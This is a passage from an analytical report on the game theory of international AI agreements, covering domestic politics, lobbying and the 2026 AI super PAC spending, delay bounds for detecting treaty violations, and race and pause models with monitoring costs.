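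This changes what the two governments will sign before the election. If the deal did not affect the result, they would sign whenever it made them jointly better off straight away, whoever they expected to win. When voters respond to the deal, B and a friendly government in A both want generous terms, because these help the friendly party stay in power. B may then give more than it needs to. If the election is close enough, the two may even sign a deal that leaves them jointly worse off in the short run.

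A hostile government has the opposite problem, because good terms help its opponents. Close to an election, it may refuse a deal that would benefit both countries. If it does sign, it gets a larger payment than a friendly government would.

The result can also reverse the Schelling conjecture, which holds that a reluctant legislature helps its government get better terms. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a more hostile opposition party can lead B to offer less, because the party becomes less likely to win the election and B has less reason to spend money on keeping it out of office. In the United States, the same party may hold enough Senate seats to block a treaty now and have a good chance of winning the presidency later, so the two effects could work in opposite directions.

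Buisseret and Bernhardt cite as evidence Rickard and Caraway's finding that the International Monetary Fund demanded less stringent labour reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. Their assumption that only one side faces an election fits talks between the United States and China fairly well. Their assumption that governments that fail to agree can try again later, losing only time, is less suitable, because a later government cannot negotiate away a powerful model that companies have already trained.

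### When lobbying makes an agreement larger or smaller

Governments also respond to organised interests. Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, add two lobbies to each country and write the government's payoff as

*G* = (1 − γ)*W* + γ(*C*₁ + *C*₂)

*W* is the country's welfare, which is its benefits from its own emissions minus the damage it suffers from all countries' emissions. *C*₁ is the money the government receives from a business lobby, *C*₂ is the money it receives from an environmental lobby, and γ is the weight the government gives to these contributions. Each lobby offers more money for policies it prefers, and the increase equals what the change in policy is worth to its members.

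If the list of signatories is fixed, a stronger business lobby leads to higher emissions. But if governments choose whether to join before the lobbies make their offers, lobbying gives a government that cares about contributions an extra reason to join. Joining commits the government to deeper cuts, so the business lobby stands to lose more and pays more to soften the policy.

Giving more weight to contributions can greatly enlarge the stable coalition, meaning one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If countries have no environmental lobby and a business lobby that represents everyone who gains from emissions, the model's equations give a stable coalition of just three countries when contributions count for nothing. It grows to six if governments value a dollar of contributions at a third of a dollar of welfare, and to 15 if they value it at half a dollar. Above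 about 62 cents, every country joins.

A larger coalition does not always mean lower emissions, because lobbying also raises emissions in each country. In the model, if governments that ignored lobbies' contributions begin to give them a little weight, total emissions rise when business is the stronger lobby and more than 14 countries are involved. In an agreement between only two countries, both would join without any lobbying, so a stronger business lobby cannot enlarge the coalition and only loosens the limit on emissions.

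Marchiori and colleagues also consider lobbies that make their offers before governments decide whether to join, and pay governments directly for that decision. A stronger business lobby then shrinks the coalition and raises emissions, while a stronger environmental lobby does the reverse. This version probably fits AI better, since companies can lobby against an agreement long before anyone signs it.

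Part of the model applies easily to AI, where a strong business lobby faces a weak opponent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes a very small group of companies, executives and investors with a clear interest in how governments regulate AI. The people exposed to AI's risks are spread across every country and much harder to organise.

Assuming a single business lobby fits AI poorly, because some AI companies ask for tighter rules. A company might oppose a limit on itself alone but welcome one that also bound its rivals. A model of AI lobbying would therefore need at least two groups of firms, with each group's contributions depending on which firms the limit covered.

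### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 campaign for the US Congress showed this split. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates directly. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Spending on races was lower, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026).

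Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections.

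The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a somewhat lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so what Leading the Future gained is unclear.

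In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. A network can also gain influence with candidates by supporting those who are going to win anyway, which is closer to how contributions work in Marchiori and colleagues' model.

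These were mostly fights over domestic regulation, so they are only indirect evidence about a treaty. They also raise a problem for applying Battaglini and Harstad's model to AI. In that model, a weak treaty wins votes only if voters know which party would comply with it. Both AI networks support candidates from both parties, and it is not obvious which party would correspond to the model's "green" party.

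### Designing agreements before there is support for them

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that most work on international AI frameworks is wasted because governments have too little political reason to adopt them. If Americans wanted to change how companies develop AI, state and federal institutions could make most of those changes without a treaty. A proposal led by China would make Washington suspicious, and smaller powers have little leverage over the United States or China. Inspections would also require the leading states to expose secrets they increasingly regard as strategic.

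Leicht's second point is that governments disagree about how important AI is and keep changing their minds as it advances. Officials might spend years on an agreement about deepfakes or jobs, only for heads of government to take over and decide that the real issue is security. Leicht says something similar happened to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important. Agreements are therefore more likely to come after a shock, and to be narrow and hastily negotiated. One of Leicht's models is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships.

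Leicht seems right that governments are unlikely to adopt a comprehensive framework while they see little to gain from it. But a crisis agreement still depends on work done beforehand. Leicht accepts much of this, and recommends keeping narrow, modular proposals "in the drawer" for leaders to use at short notice. In addition to drafts, a limit on AI training would require ways of counting chips and inspecting data centres, which cannot be developed during an emergency summit. An agreement reached after the crisis would also come too late if the crisis were irreversible.

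Other countries' demands and offers can also change support at home, as Putnam argued they did at Bonn. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, generous terms can keep a friendly government in office. A proposal that looks hopeless today might therefore gain support if it came with concessions that voters or undecided legislators cared about.

Leicht's preferred example, the 2015 deal to restrain Iran's nuclear programme, also blurs the distinction between preventive and reactive agreements. It was meant to prevent Iran from getting a bomb, but Leicht counts it as reactive because the danger of nuclear weapons was already clear. By that standard, an AI limit agreed after serious misuse but before a catastrophe would be reactive too. Leicht concedes that the deal did not last, and Buisseret and Bernhardt use it as an example of an agreement at risk from a change of government.

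## The general theory of how delay weakens cooperation

A late penalty deters less than a prompt one, partly because the leader who cheated may have left office by then and partly because of ordinary impatience. Game theorists combine such reasons in a discount rate and use it to calculate how slow a response can be before a promise to hold back stops being credible.

### The longest delay an agreement can survive

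Suppose two states agree to limit AI training. While both comply, each receives *C* per year. A state that secretly breaks the limit receives *T* per year until the other responds. After that, both race permanently and each receives *P* per year. As in any prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *C* > *P*. The time from the start of the violation to the response, *L*, is the detection delay plus the implementation delay.

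With a discount rate of *r*, a payoff *t* years away counts *e*⁻ʳᵗ times its size, so receiving *C* every year for ever is worth *C*/*r* today. A cheater receives *T* for *L* years and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *e*⁻ʳᴸ) + *Pe*⁻ʳᴸ] / *r*

Cheating does not pay if this is no more than *C*/*r*. Rearranging gives the longest delay at which both states still comply:

*L* ≤ (1/*r*) ln[(*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *C*)]

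Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition in different notation.

Take *T* = 5, *C* = 3 and *P* = 1, and let *r* be 0.30 a year, made up of 0.05 for impatience and 0.25 for the leader's chance of losing office. The second figure is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *L* can then be at most 2.3 years. Now add a yearly hazard of 0.50 that an AI breakthrough ends the game. The discount rate rises to 0.80 and the limit falls to 0.87 years, or a little over ten months. All these inputs are illustrative, and the answer moves a good deal when they change:

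| Payoffs | Longest delay at *r* = 0.30 | Longest delay at *r* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *C* = 3, *P* = 1 | 2.3 years | 0.87 years |
| Cheating pays more (*T* = 9) | 0.96 years | 0.36 years |
| Cooperation pays more (*C* = 4) | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Punishment is harsher (*P* = −3) | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |

Ten months is not long for governments. If inspectors need six months to discover a secret training run, a little over four months remain for the response. The law of treaties normally requires a state to give three months' notice before suspending a treaty, which would leave about six weeks.

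The calculation also assumes that a breakthrough leaves a cheater no better off than a state that complied. If a breakthrough during the violation instead brings the cheater a prize worth 2, then with a hazard of 0.50 the value of cheating rises from 5 to 6 a year, and the longest tolerable delay falls to 0.64 years. The punishment must also still work when it arrives, and in an AI pause it would not if the response window had already closed.

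A violator seldom knows when the other side will catch it. If discovery and response occur at a constant hazard rate *q*, both states comply when *r*(*T* − *C*) ≤ *q*(*C* − *P*), which is the continuous-time version of the condition that Dasdan proved for uncertain alarms. The average delay, 1/*q*, can then be as long as 3.3 years at a discount rate of 0.30, and 1.25 years at 0.80. These limits are longer than those for a fixed delay because the violator might be caught early, and earlier punishments are discounted less. Surprise inspections may therefore deter violations better than inspections at fixed intervals, if the average interval is the same.

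### Why patience can slow the talks

The delay bound suggests that cooperation is easiest among patient governments. Fearon's main argument is that this holds only once they have a deal. Before two states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one from many possibilities, and a state that cares about the distant future has more reason to hold out for good terms.

Fearon models the talks as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. Suppose there are only two possible deals. One gives State 1 a payoff of 4 a year and State 2 a payoff of 2, and the other does the reverse. Until they agree, both race and receive 1 a year. The state that holds out longer receives an extra 2 a year for ever, which is worth 2/*r* today at a discount rate of *r*. A state gives up 1 a year by waiting, because it would receive 2 instead of 1 if it gave way. In the equilibrium with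 the longest delay, each state is indifferent between giving way and waiting a moment longer, which requires the other to give way at a rate of *r*/2 per year. The expected time to agreement is then 1/*r* years.

| Discount rate per year | Longest delay, equal deal (3 each) | Longest delay, unequal deal (4 and 2) | Expected time to agree on who gets 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 5.8 years | 20 years |
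| 0.30 | 2.3 years | 0.96 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.80 | 0.87 years | 0.36 years | 1.25 years |

A government that thinks a breakthrough is near has good reason to reach a deal quickly, but it then has very little time to detect cheating. The unequal deal can survive less delay in detection because the state with the worse terms, which receives 2, has more to gain by breaking it. So when a reluctant legislature wins better terms for its own side, it may also make faster inspections necessary.

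The times in the last column are for the worst case. In other equilibria one side gives way at once, and the states could also agree on 3 each. When each side knows the other's costs and can make any offer, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Part of Fearon's reply is that domestic politics makes new offers rare, because a leader may have to rebuild a consensus among agencies and interest groups for each one. Uncertainty can also cause delay, because a state that can tolerate having no deal may hold out to prove it. Fearon's own example is milder than the one above. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and a prize that makes the better deal 20 per cent more valuable, the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

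The history of arms control gives the argument some support. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory as a cover for spying, and neither side bargained very seriously. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere needed no inspectors, because each state could easily detect the other's tests and respond in kind. After satellites made it possible to verify limits on missiles, the hard questions in the first strategic arms talks were which missiles to count and who would back down.

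Fearon also thinks the Eisenhower administration was deliberately holding out. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected the Soviet economy to give way first and wrote in 1955 that American military potential was "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon credits the political scientist Matthew Evangelista with a competing explanation, that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not mind the arms race and could block concessions. Fearon answers that the Chiefs had no formal veto, but accepts that their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay came from patience and how much from domestic politics.

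A domestic rule can also speed up talks. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, negotiators made the decisive concessions just before the president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. But in the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times.

Researchers who study negotiations often report that the parties worried little about cheating. Fearon warns against concluding from this that enforcement is easy, because governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they doubt they can enforce. The negotiations that researchers study therefore leave out the cases where enforcement is hardest.

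Fearon could not measure discount rates directly, so he compared types of agreement by how long the parties expected them to last. Border disputes, where a settlement is meant to be permanent, often last for decades, while governments arrange joint interventions in currency markets quickly. The two differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for AI, a treaty with frequent reviews would be easier to conclude than a permanent one, since neither side would be fixing the terms for good.

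### Why many confirmations may not be enough

Two governments that agree on what to do in an emergency still have to act together when it comes. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) examined this problem for two players, only one of whom learns which situation they are in. Their computers exchange messages and confirmations automatically, and each message has a small chance of getting lost.

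Suppose there is a less than even chance that State 1 discovers that a new kind of model is dangerous. If there is a danger, each state gains 1 when both halt training, but a state that halts alone loses 2. A state that continues gets 0. When State 1 discovers the danger, its computer sends a warning. State 2's computer confirms the warning, State 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost.

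If State 2 receives no warning, there is probably no danger, so it continues training. Suppose State 1 has sent a warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning or the confirmation was lost. The probability that the warning was lost is 50.3 per cent, slightly more than half because a confirmation can be lost only if the warning arrived. If the warning was lost, State 2 continues. Even if State 2 would halt after receiving the warning, State 1's expected payoff from halting is 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 = −0.51, so State 1 continues too.

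State 2 faces the same odds if it has confirmed a warning and heard nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than State 1's next message, and in that case State 1 continues. The same argument applies at every step, so both states continue even after a hundred confirmations. Each state then knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but the number of levels is always finite, and game theorists call a fact "common knowledge" only if there are infinitely many.

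The result depends on the payoffs. If a state that halted alone lost only 0.5, State 1 would gain by halting as soon as it had sent the warning. The result also depends on confirmations being automatic. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) lets the players decide whether to send messages, each of which lowers the sender's payoff. This version has several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages, but in another they send a single message and coordinate whenever it arrives. Because they don't expect a confirmation, not receiving one doesn't make them doubt that the message arrived. In the AI example, State 1 would then halt after sending one warning, because it is 99 per cent sure that State 2 has received it.

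Other critics doubt that officials would carry the reasoning through so many steps. However, according to *Faulty Communication*, the paradox also holds outside Rubinstein's original setup, with more realistic message timing and more players, and it may hold even when players choose whether to communicate. In *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge*, Morris accepts that such puzzles can seem remote from practical concerns but argues that they help to explain how people coordinate under uncertainty.

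With two players, collective action becomes less likely as more confirmations become available. But De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, found that larger groups can settle on equilibria in which they need only a few confirmations.

A third party can avoid the chain of confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In the AI example, suppose an international body warns both states separately. A state that receives the warning gains by halting as long as each message has less than a one in three chance of failing. Two governments could get much the same benefit without a mediator if they agreed beforehand which single message obliges both to act. A more reliable hotline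 would not settle which message that is. The agreement would also save time, since every confirmation that officials have to clear adds another delay.

### Evidence that arrives late

Economists who study repeated games have found conditions under which late evidence does little damage, although the delay bound treats it as purely harmful. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) considered players who learn about each other's actions only after a delay. The delay may vary, and the other players cannot observe it.

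When the delay has a known maximum, they divide time into separate "threads". Suppose two states choose each month whether to comply and learn of each other's choice at most two months late. They can treat January, April, July and October as one game, February, May, August and November as another, and the remaining months as a third. By April both know what happened in January, so within each thread no evidence is late. Any outcome that sufficiently patient players could sustain with immediate evidence is therefore still possible, if they are patient enough.

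Using more threads puts each thread's next round further away, so cooperation requires more patience. In the prisoner's dilemma set out at the start, where detection was certain and prompt, a discount factor of 0.5 was enough. If evidence can be up to eleven months late, the states need twelve threads and a monthly discount factor of at least 0.944, which compounds to 0.5 over a year. The delay bound gives the same answer, since it allows a one-year delay in that game only if the discount rate is at most 0.69 per year. At a rate of 0.80, which includes the breakthrough hazard, the states are not patient enough to sustain cooperation.

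The condition that players be "patient enough" is therefore hard to meet for AI. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) also finds that patient players can overcome fixed delays, even when the delays differ between players. But it gives an example in which a delay rules out some equilibria for a range of discount factors.

Fudenberg and colleagues also allow for delays with no upper limit and for evidence that never arrives. Two players can still cooperate if the evidence seldom fails to arrive and is nearly always accurate when it does. When the evidence is ambiguous, they let the players exchange reports. Cooperation then requires that a player who has missed a piece of evidence can expect someone else to have seen it, since that gives each player a reason to report truthfully. A joint commission in which states compare inspection results could serve this purpose, provided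 they do not all depend on the same satellite or inspectors.

### When slower reports help

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) compared how a lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reports affect cooperation. All three help cooperation in the same way if players observe each other perfectly. When the evidence is noisy, their effects differ, and faster reports can make cooperation harder.

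Punishments sometimes fall on states that complied. Suppose a monthly satellite reading looks suspicious in 10 per cent of months when both states comply and in 50 per cent of months when one cheats. Let *g* be the gain from one month of cheating. If the states react to each reading, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so a punished state must lose at least 2.5*g* for the threat to deter cheating. False alarms trigger the same punishment in 10 per cent of months when both comply, which takes an average of at least 0.25*g* a month from each state.

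Now suppose the states see the readings only once a quarter and punish when at least two of the three look suspicious. A quarter without cheating triggers punishment 2.8 per cent of the time, and one month of cheating raises this to 10 per cent. The loss from punishment must now be about 14*g*, but the average loss from false alarms is about 0.13*g* a month, roughly half as much as before.

Slower reports deter cheating here because they also keep the potential cheater uninformed. If the states instead received the readings monthly and waited until the end of the quarter to act, they would lose this benefit, because a state that saw two clear readings would know that it could cheat safely in the third month.

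The heavier punishment works only if states are patient, however. With the payoffs used for the delay bound, a state loses 40 times its monthly gain from cheating if cooperation collapses permanently and the discount rate is 0.30. At 0.80 it loses only 15 times the gain, even before subtracting losses from false alarms, so quarterly reports would barely deter cheating, if at all. The example also lets a cheater continue for three months before anyone checks. That may be acceptable for a slow build-up of chips, but hardly for a training run that could finish within the quarter.

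### Copying others on old information

Evolutionary game theory models a large population that gradually adopts whichever strategy has been doing better, without assuming that players calculate what is best. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, by Alboszta and Miękisz, studies games in which each of two strategies does better when it is rare, so the population tends towards a stable mixture.

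They added delay in two ways. When players imitate others on the basis of old payoffs, the mixture remains stable if the delay is short, but a long delay makes the population swing back and forth around it. The players keep switching to a strategy after it has become too common to pay. An earlier result by Tao and Wang, which Alboszta and Miękisz extended, puts the threshold at

π(*g*₁ + *g*₂)/(2*g*₁*g*₂)

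where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gains from switching when everyone else plays the first or the second strategy. If both gains equal 1, the mixture becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 3.1 units of time. Doubling both gains halves that limit. In the other version, players produce offspring who join the game only after a delay, and the mixture is stable however long the delay is.

*Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) examines a case in which past cooperation changes the payoffs themselves. Delay does not move the equilibria in this case either, but their stability again changes at a critical delay.

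These models fit many countries copying each other's AI rules better than they fit two rivals negotiating a treaty. If strict rules worked better when most countries had lax ones, and vice versa, governments relying on old evidence might all tighten their rules at once and later all loosen them. A prisoner's dilemma without punishment has no stable mix of strategies for delay to disrupt. Each country always does better by cheating, so fresher information would only make cheating spread faster.

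## Delay in models of AI races and pauses

In the general theory, the longest delay an agreement can survive depends on how much a state gains by cheating and how patient the states are. AI adds another limit, because a secret programme may overtake a paused rival within months, and a later response may be unable to undo the violator's gain. The time a state has to respond before that point is its response window. The early models of AI races have no response window because each player moves only once.

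### Races with a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of how AI developers might cut corners on safety to win a race. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and knowing more about rivals' progress can make a disaster more likely. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how the danger of a race between countries depends on what each country knows about the others' capabilities and on how decisive winning would be. In a race with a single move, a player who learns about a rival's progress may hurry, but no player has a later move in which to respond to a violation.

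Roussel and colleagues also use a single move, but they let a catastrophe outweigh the value of winning. A state that safely develops superintelligence first receives 1, and the other receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of the system, both states lose *C*. A state that pauses takes every precaution and creates no risk. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

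Racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a paused rival by *e*ᴮ, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and a higher σ makes the result depend less on which state is more capable. If the other state pauses, pausing is the better choice when

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ)/(1 − *s*) − 1

where *q* is the other state's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

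Under a mutual pause, two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 each have an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, and its expected payoff becomes 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). A state therefore keeps the pause if *C* is at least 1.59, meaning that it thinks losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

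Pausing while the other state races is harder to justify, and needs a *C* of at least 8.86. These thresholds, and the matching ones for unequal states, produce the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. In the last column, one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice:

| Situation | Stable outcome | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
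| Preemption | both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Trust | both pause or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | does not arise |
| Subversion | leader pauses, laggard races | does not arise | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

Equal states are in the Trust situation over a wide range of *C*, meaning each will pause if it expects the other to. Slow or ambiguous messages would do the most harm in this situation. In Subversion, the laggard races even though the leader pauses, so reassuring messages would not help.

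A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to keep. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal states need a *C* of only 0.81. Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the threshold, to 0.76. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one state always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which one. They interpret it instead as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

They acknowledge leaving out the political games inside each country. A simple way to include domestic politics is to suppose that the leader counts only half of the catastrophe's cost, *C*. The leader then keeps the pause only if 0.5*C* is at least 1.59, which means *C* must be at least 3.18. If *C* is between 1.59 and 3.18, the leader abandons the pause even though keeping it would be better for the country.

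Short terms of office could produce this gap, but only if the benefits of racing arrive before the costs. A leader who discounts a win and a catastrophe equally has the same threshold as the country. Suppose instead that the win brings immediate prestige and the catastrophe would come about 2.8 years later. If the leader's yearly hazard of losing office is 0.25, the figure used for the delay bound, there is an even chance that the leader will have left by then. A leader who cares only about what happens while in office would therefore give the catastrophe half its full weight.

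### Races in rounds

Abraham and colleagues add time by letting two countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. In the meantime, each earns returns from ordinary AI progress. If neither country can react to the other, restraint is worthwhile only if these returns make up for what a country would gain by accelerating. With the payoffs from the first section's table, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint must bring in at least 0.11 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must bring in at least 1 more.

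Abraham and colleagues also allow each country to punish cheating by accelerating permanently from the next round. Leaving aside the interim returns, mutual restraint then holds if

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

where *c* is the shared cost of acceleration, *p* is the chance that a round passes without AGI, and (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is the threshold from the single-round game. With the same payoffs, the condition is 1 > 2(1 − *p*), so AGI must have less than an even chance of arriving before the punishment starts.

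The length of a round is therefore a delay, although Abraham and colleagues do not measure it in months. Suppose a round is the time a country needs to detect cheating and respond. If AGI arrives at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, detection and response together can take at most 1.4 years. At a rate of 1 a year, the limit is about eight months.

This version assumes that the punishment still works when it comes. A cheater gets one round of better odds, and after that the two countries race as equals. In reality a cheater might keep its lead or use it to pull further ahead. Root extends a related model to risks that accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

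### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the response window from the technology itself. The model covers a leading country and a follower from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second. The follower starts six months behind.

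The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up ideas developed by the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed *a*, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months, where *G* is the gap in capability and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. This is the catch-up time. A follower that gets about 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion needs roughly 12 months to close a six-month gap, because only its slower research is left for the final stretch. Gan's full calculation, in which research speeds up as models improve, also starts from 12 months.

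The catch-up time shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply. They stop improving their models, but they keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year of the pause has the same gap to close but far more computing power. The catch-up time falls from 12 months if the follower cheats from the start to 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

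Negotiators who set one standard for the whole pause could easily miss this. A rule that inspectors must find any violation within ten months would be good enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later, a follower that cheated could overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

### Paying for enough monitoring

Gan then asks whether the two countries would accept an agreement and keep it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, the expected number of findings per month if a country is cheating. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays 27*m* in advance and then either pauses or secretly advances. If inspectors catch a cheater within the response window, the other country can restart its programme or keep waiting.

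The payoffs depend on survival, control and cost. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at another 4, and in an open race each expects half of the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Before any payment for monitoring, this gives:

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
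|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Monitoring first has to deter cheating. If the response window is *w* months, inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ. A cheater they catch ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one they miss gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating does not pay if

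*mw* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

This requires only a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheater in time.

Both countries must also prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. For that much monitoring to deter cheating, the response window must be at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5/27), or 6.89 months.

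As the pause goes on and the catch-up time falls, the countries need more monitoring, until it costs more than cooperation is worth:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The two amounts meet at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

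Even while the agreement holds, it gives weak protection against a government that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret programme has a 68 per cent chance of overtaking the leader before inspectors find it. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start of the pause lowers this only to 51 per cent. To be fairly safe from a breakout, and not just make one unprofitable on average, a government would need much cheaper inspections.

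### What a month of delay costs

The table above assumes that a country can respond as soon as inspectors find a violation. If the response takes ℓ months to put into effect, the follower's catch-up time must cover both that implementation delay and the window that deterrence needs:

catch-up time ≥ ℓ + 6.89 months

Gan reports how long the agreement lasts for delays of up to two months. The later rows below come from interpolating between Gan's catch-up times:

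| Implementation delay (months) | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation holds | If monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 9.9 | about 7 | about 21 |
| 4 | 10.9 | about 4 | about 17 |
| 5 | 11.9 | less than 1 | about 13 |

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by three or four months. The catch-up time starts at 12 months and never gets longer, so the agreement cannot begin if the delay exceeds 12 − 6.89, or about 5.1 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit is about 8.5 months.

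Ordinary legal procedure could use up much of this time. With the three months' notice that the law of treaties normally requires before a suspension, Gan's agreement would last about seven months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI limit, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. That seems reasonable for the case it concerns, in which a country outside the treaty is catching up. But if the same notice applied before a member could answer a violation, Gan's agreement would last only about four months, so a treaty would need a separate and much faster procedure for violations.

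The 5.1 months must also cover any time the leader spends pausing alone. Suppose the leader stops when the treaty is signed, but the follower carries on until its legislature has voted. After three months, the follower needs only nine more to catch up, which leaves about two months to respond to a later violation. If the vote takes longer than 5.1 months, the agreement is no longer worth joining by the time it passes.

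The leader can avoid waiting alone by racing until both sides are ready. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months. But racing while the treaty is being approved adds to the danger that the treaty is meant to reduce, and a full-speed race lasts only 18 months. If both countries applied the treaty provisionally as soon as they signed it, neither would have to wait alone.

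A short agreement also achieves less. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause and 7 per cent after a 24-month one. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the transition. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until that country also completes the transition, a 24-month pause lowers the chance only to 79 per cent.

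### How far to trust the numbers

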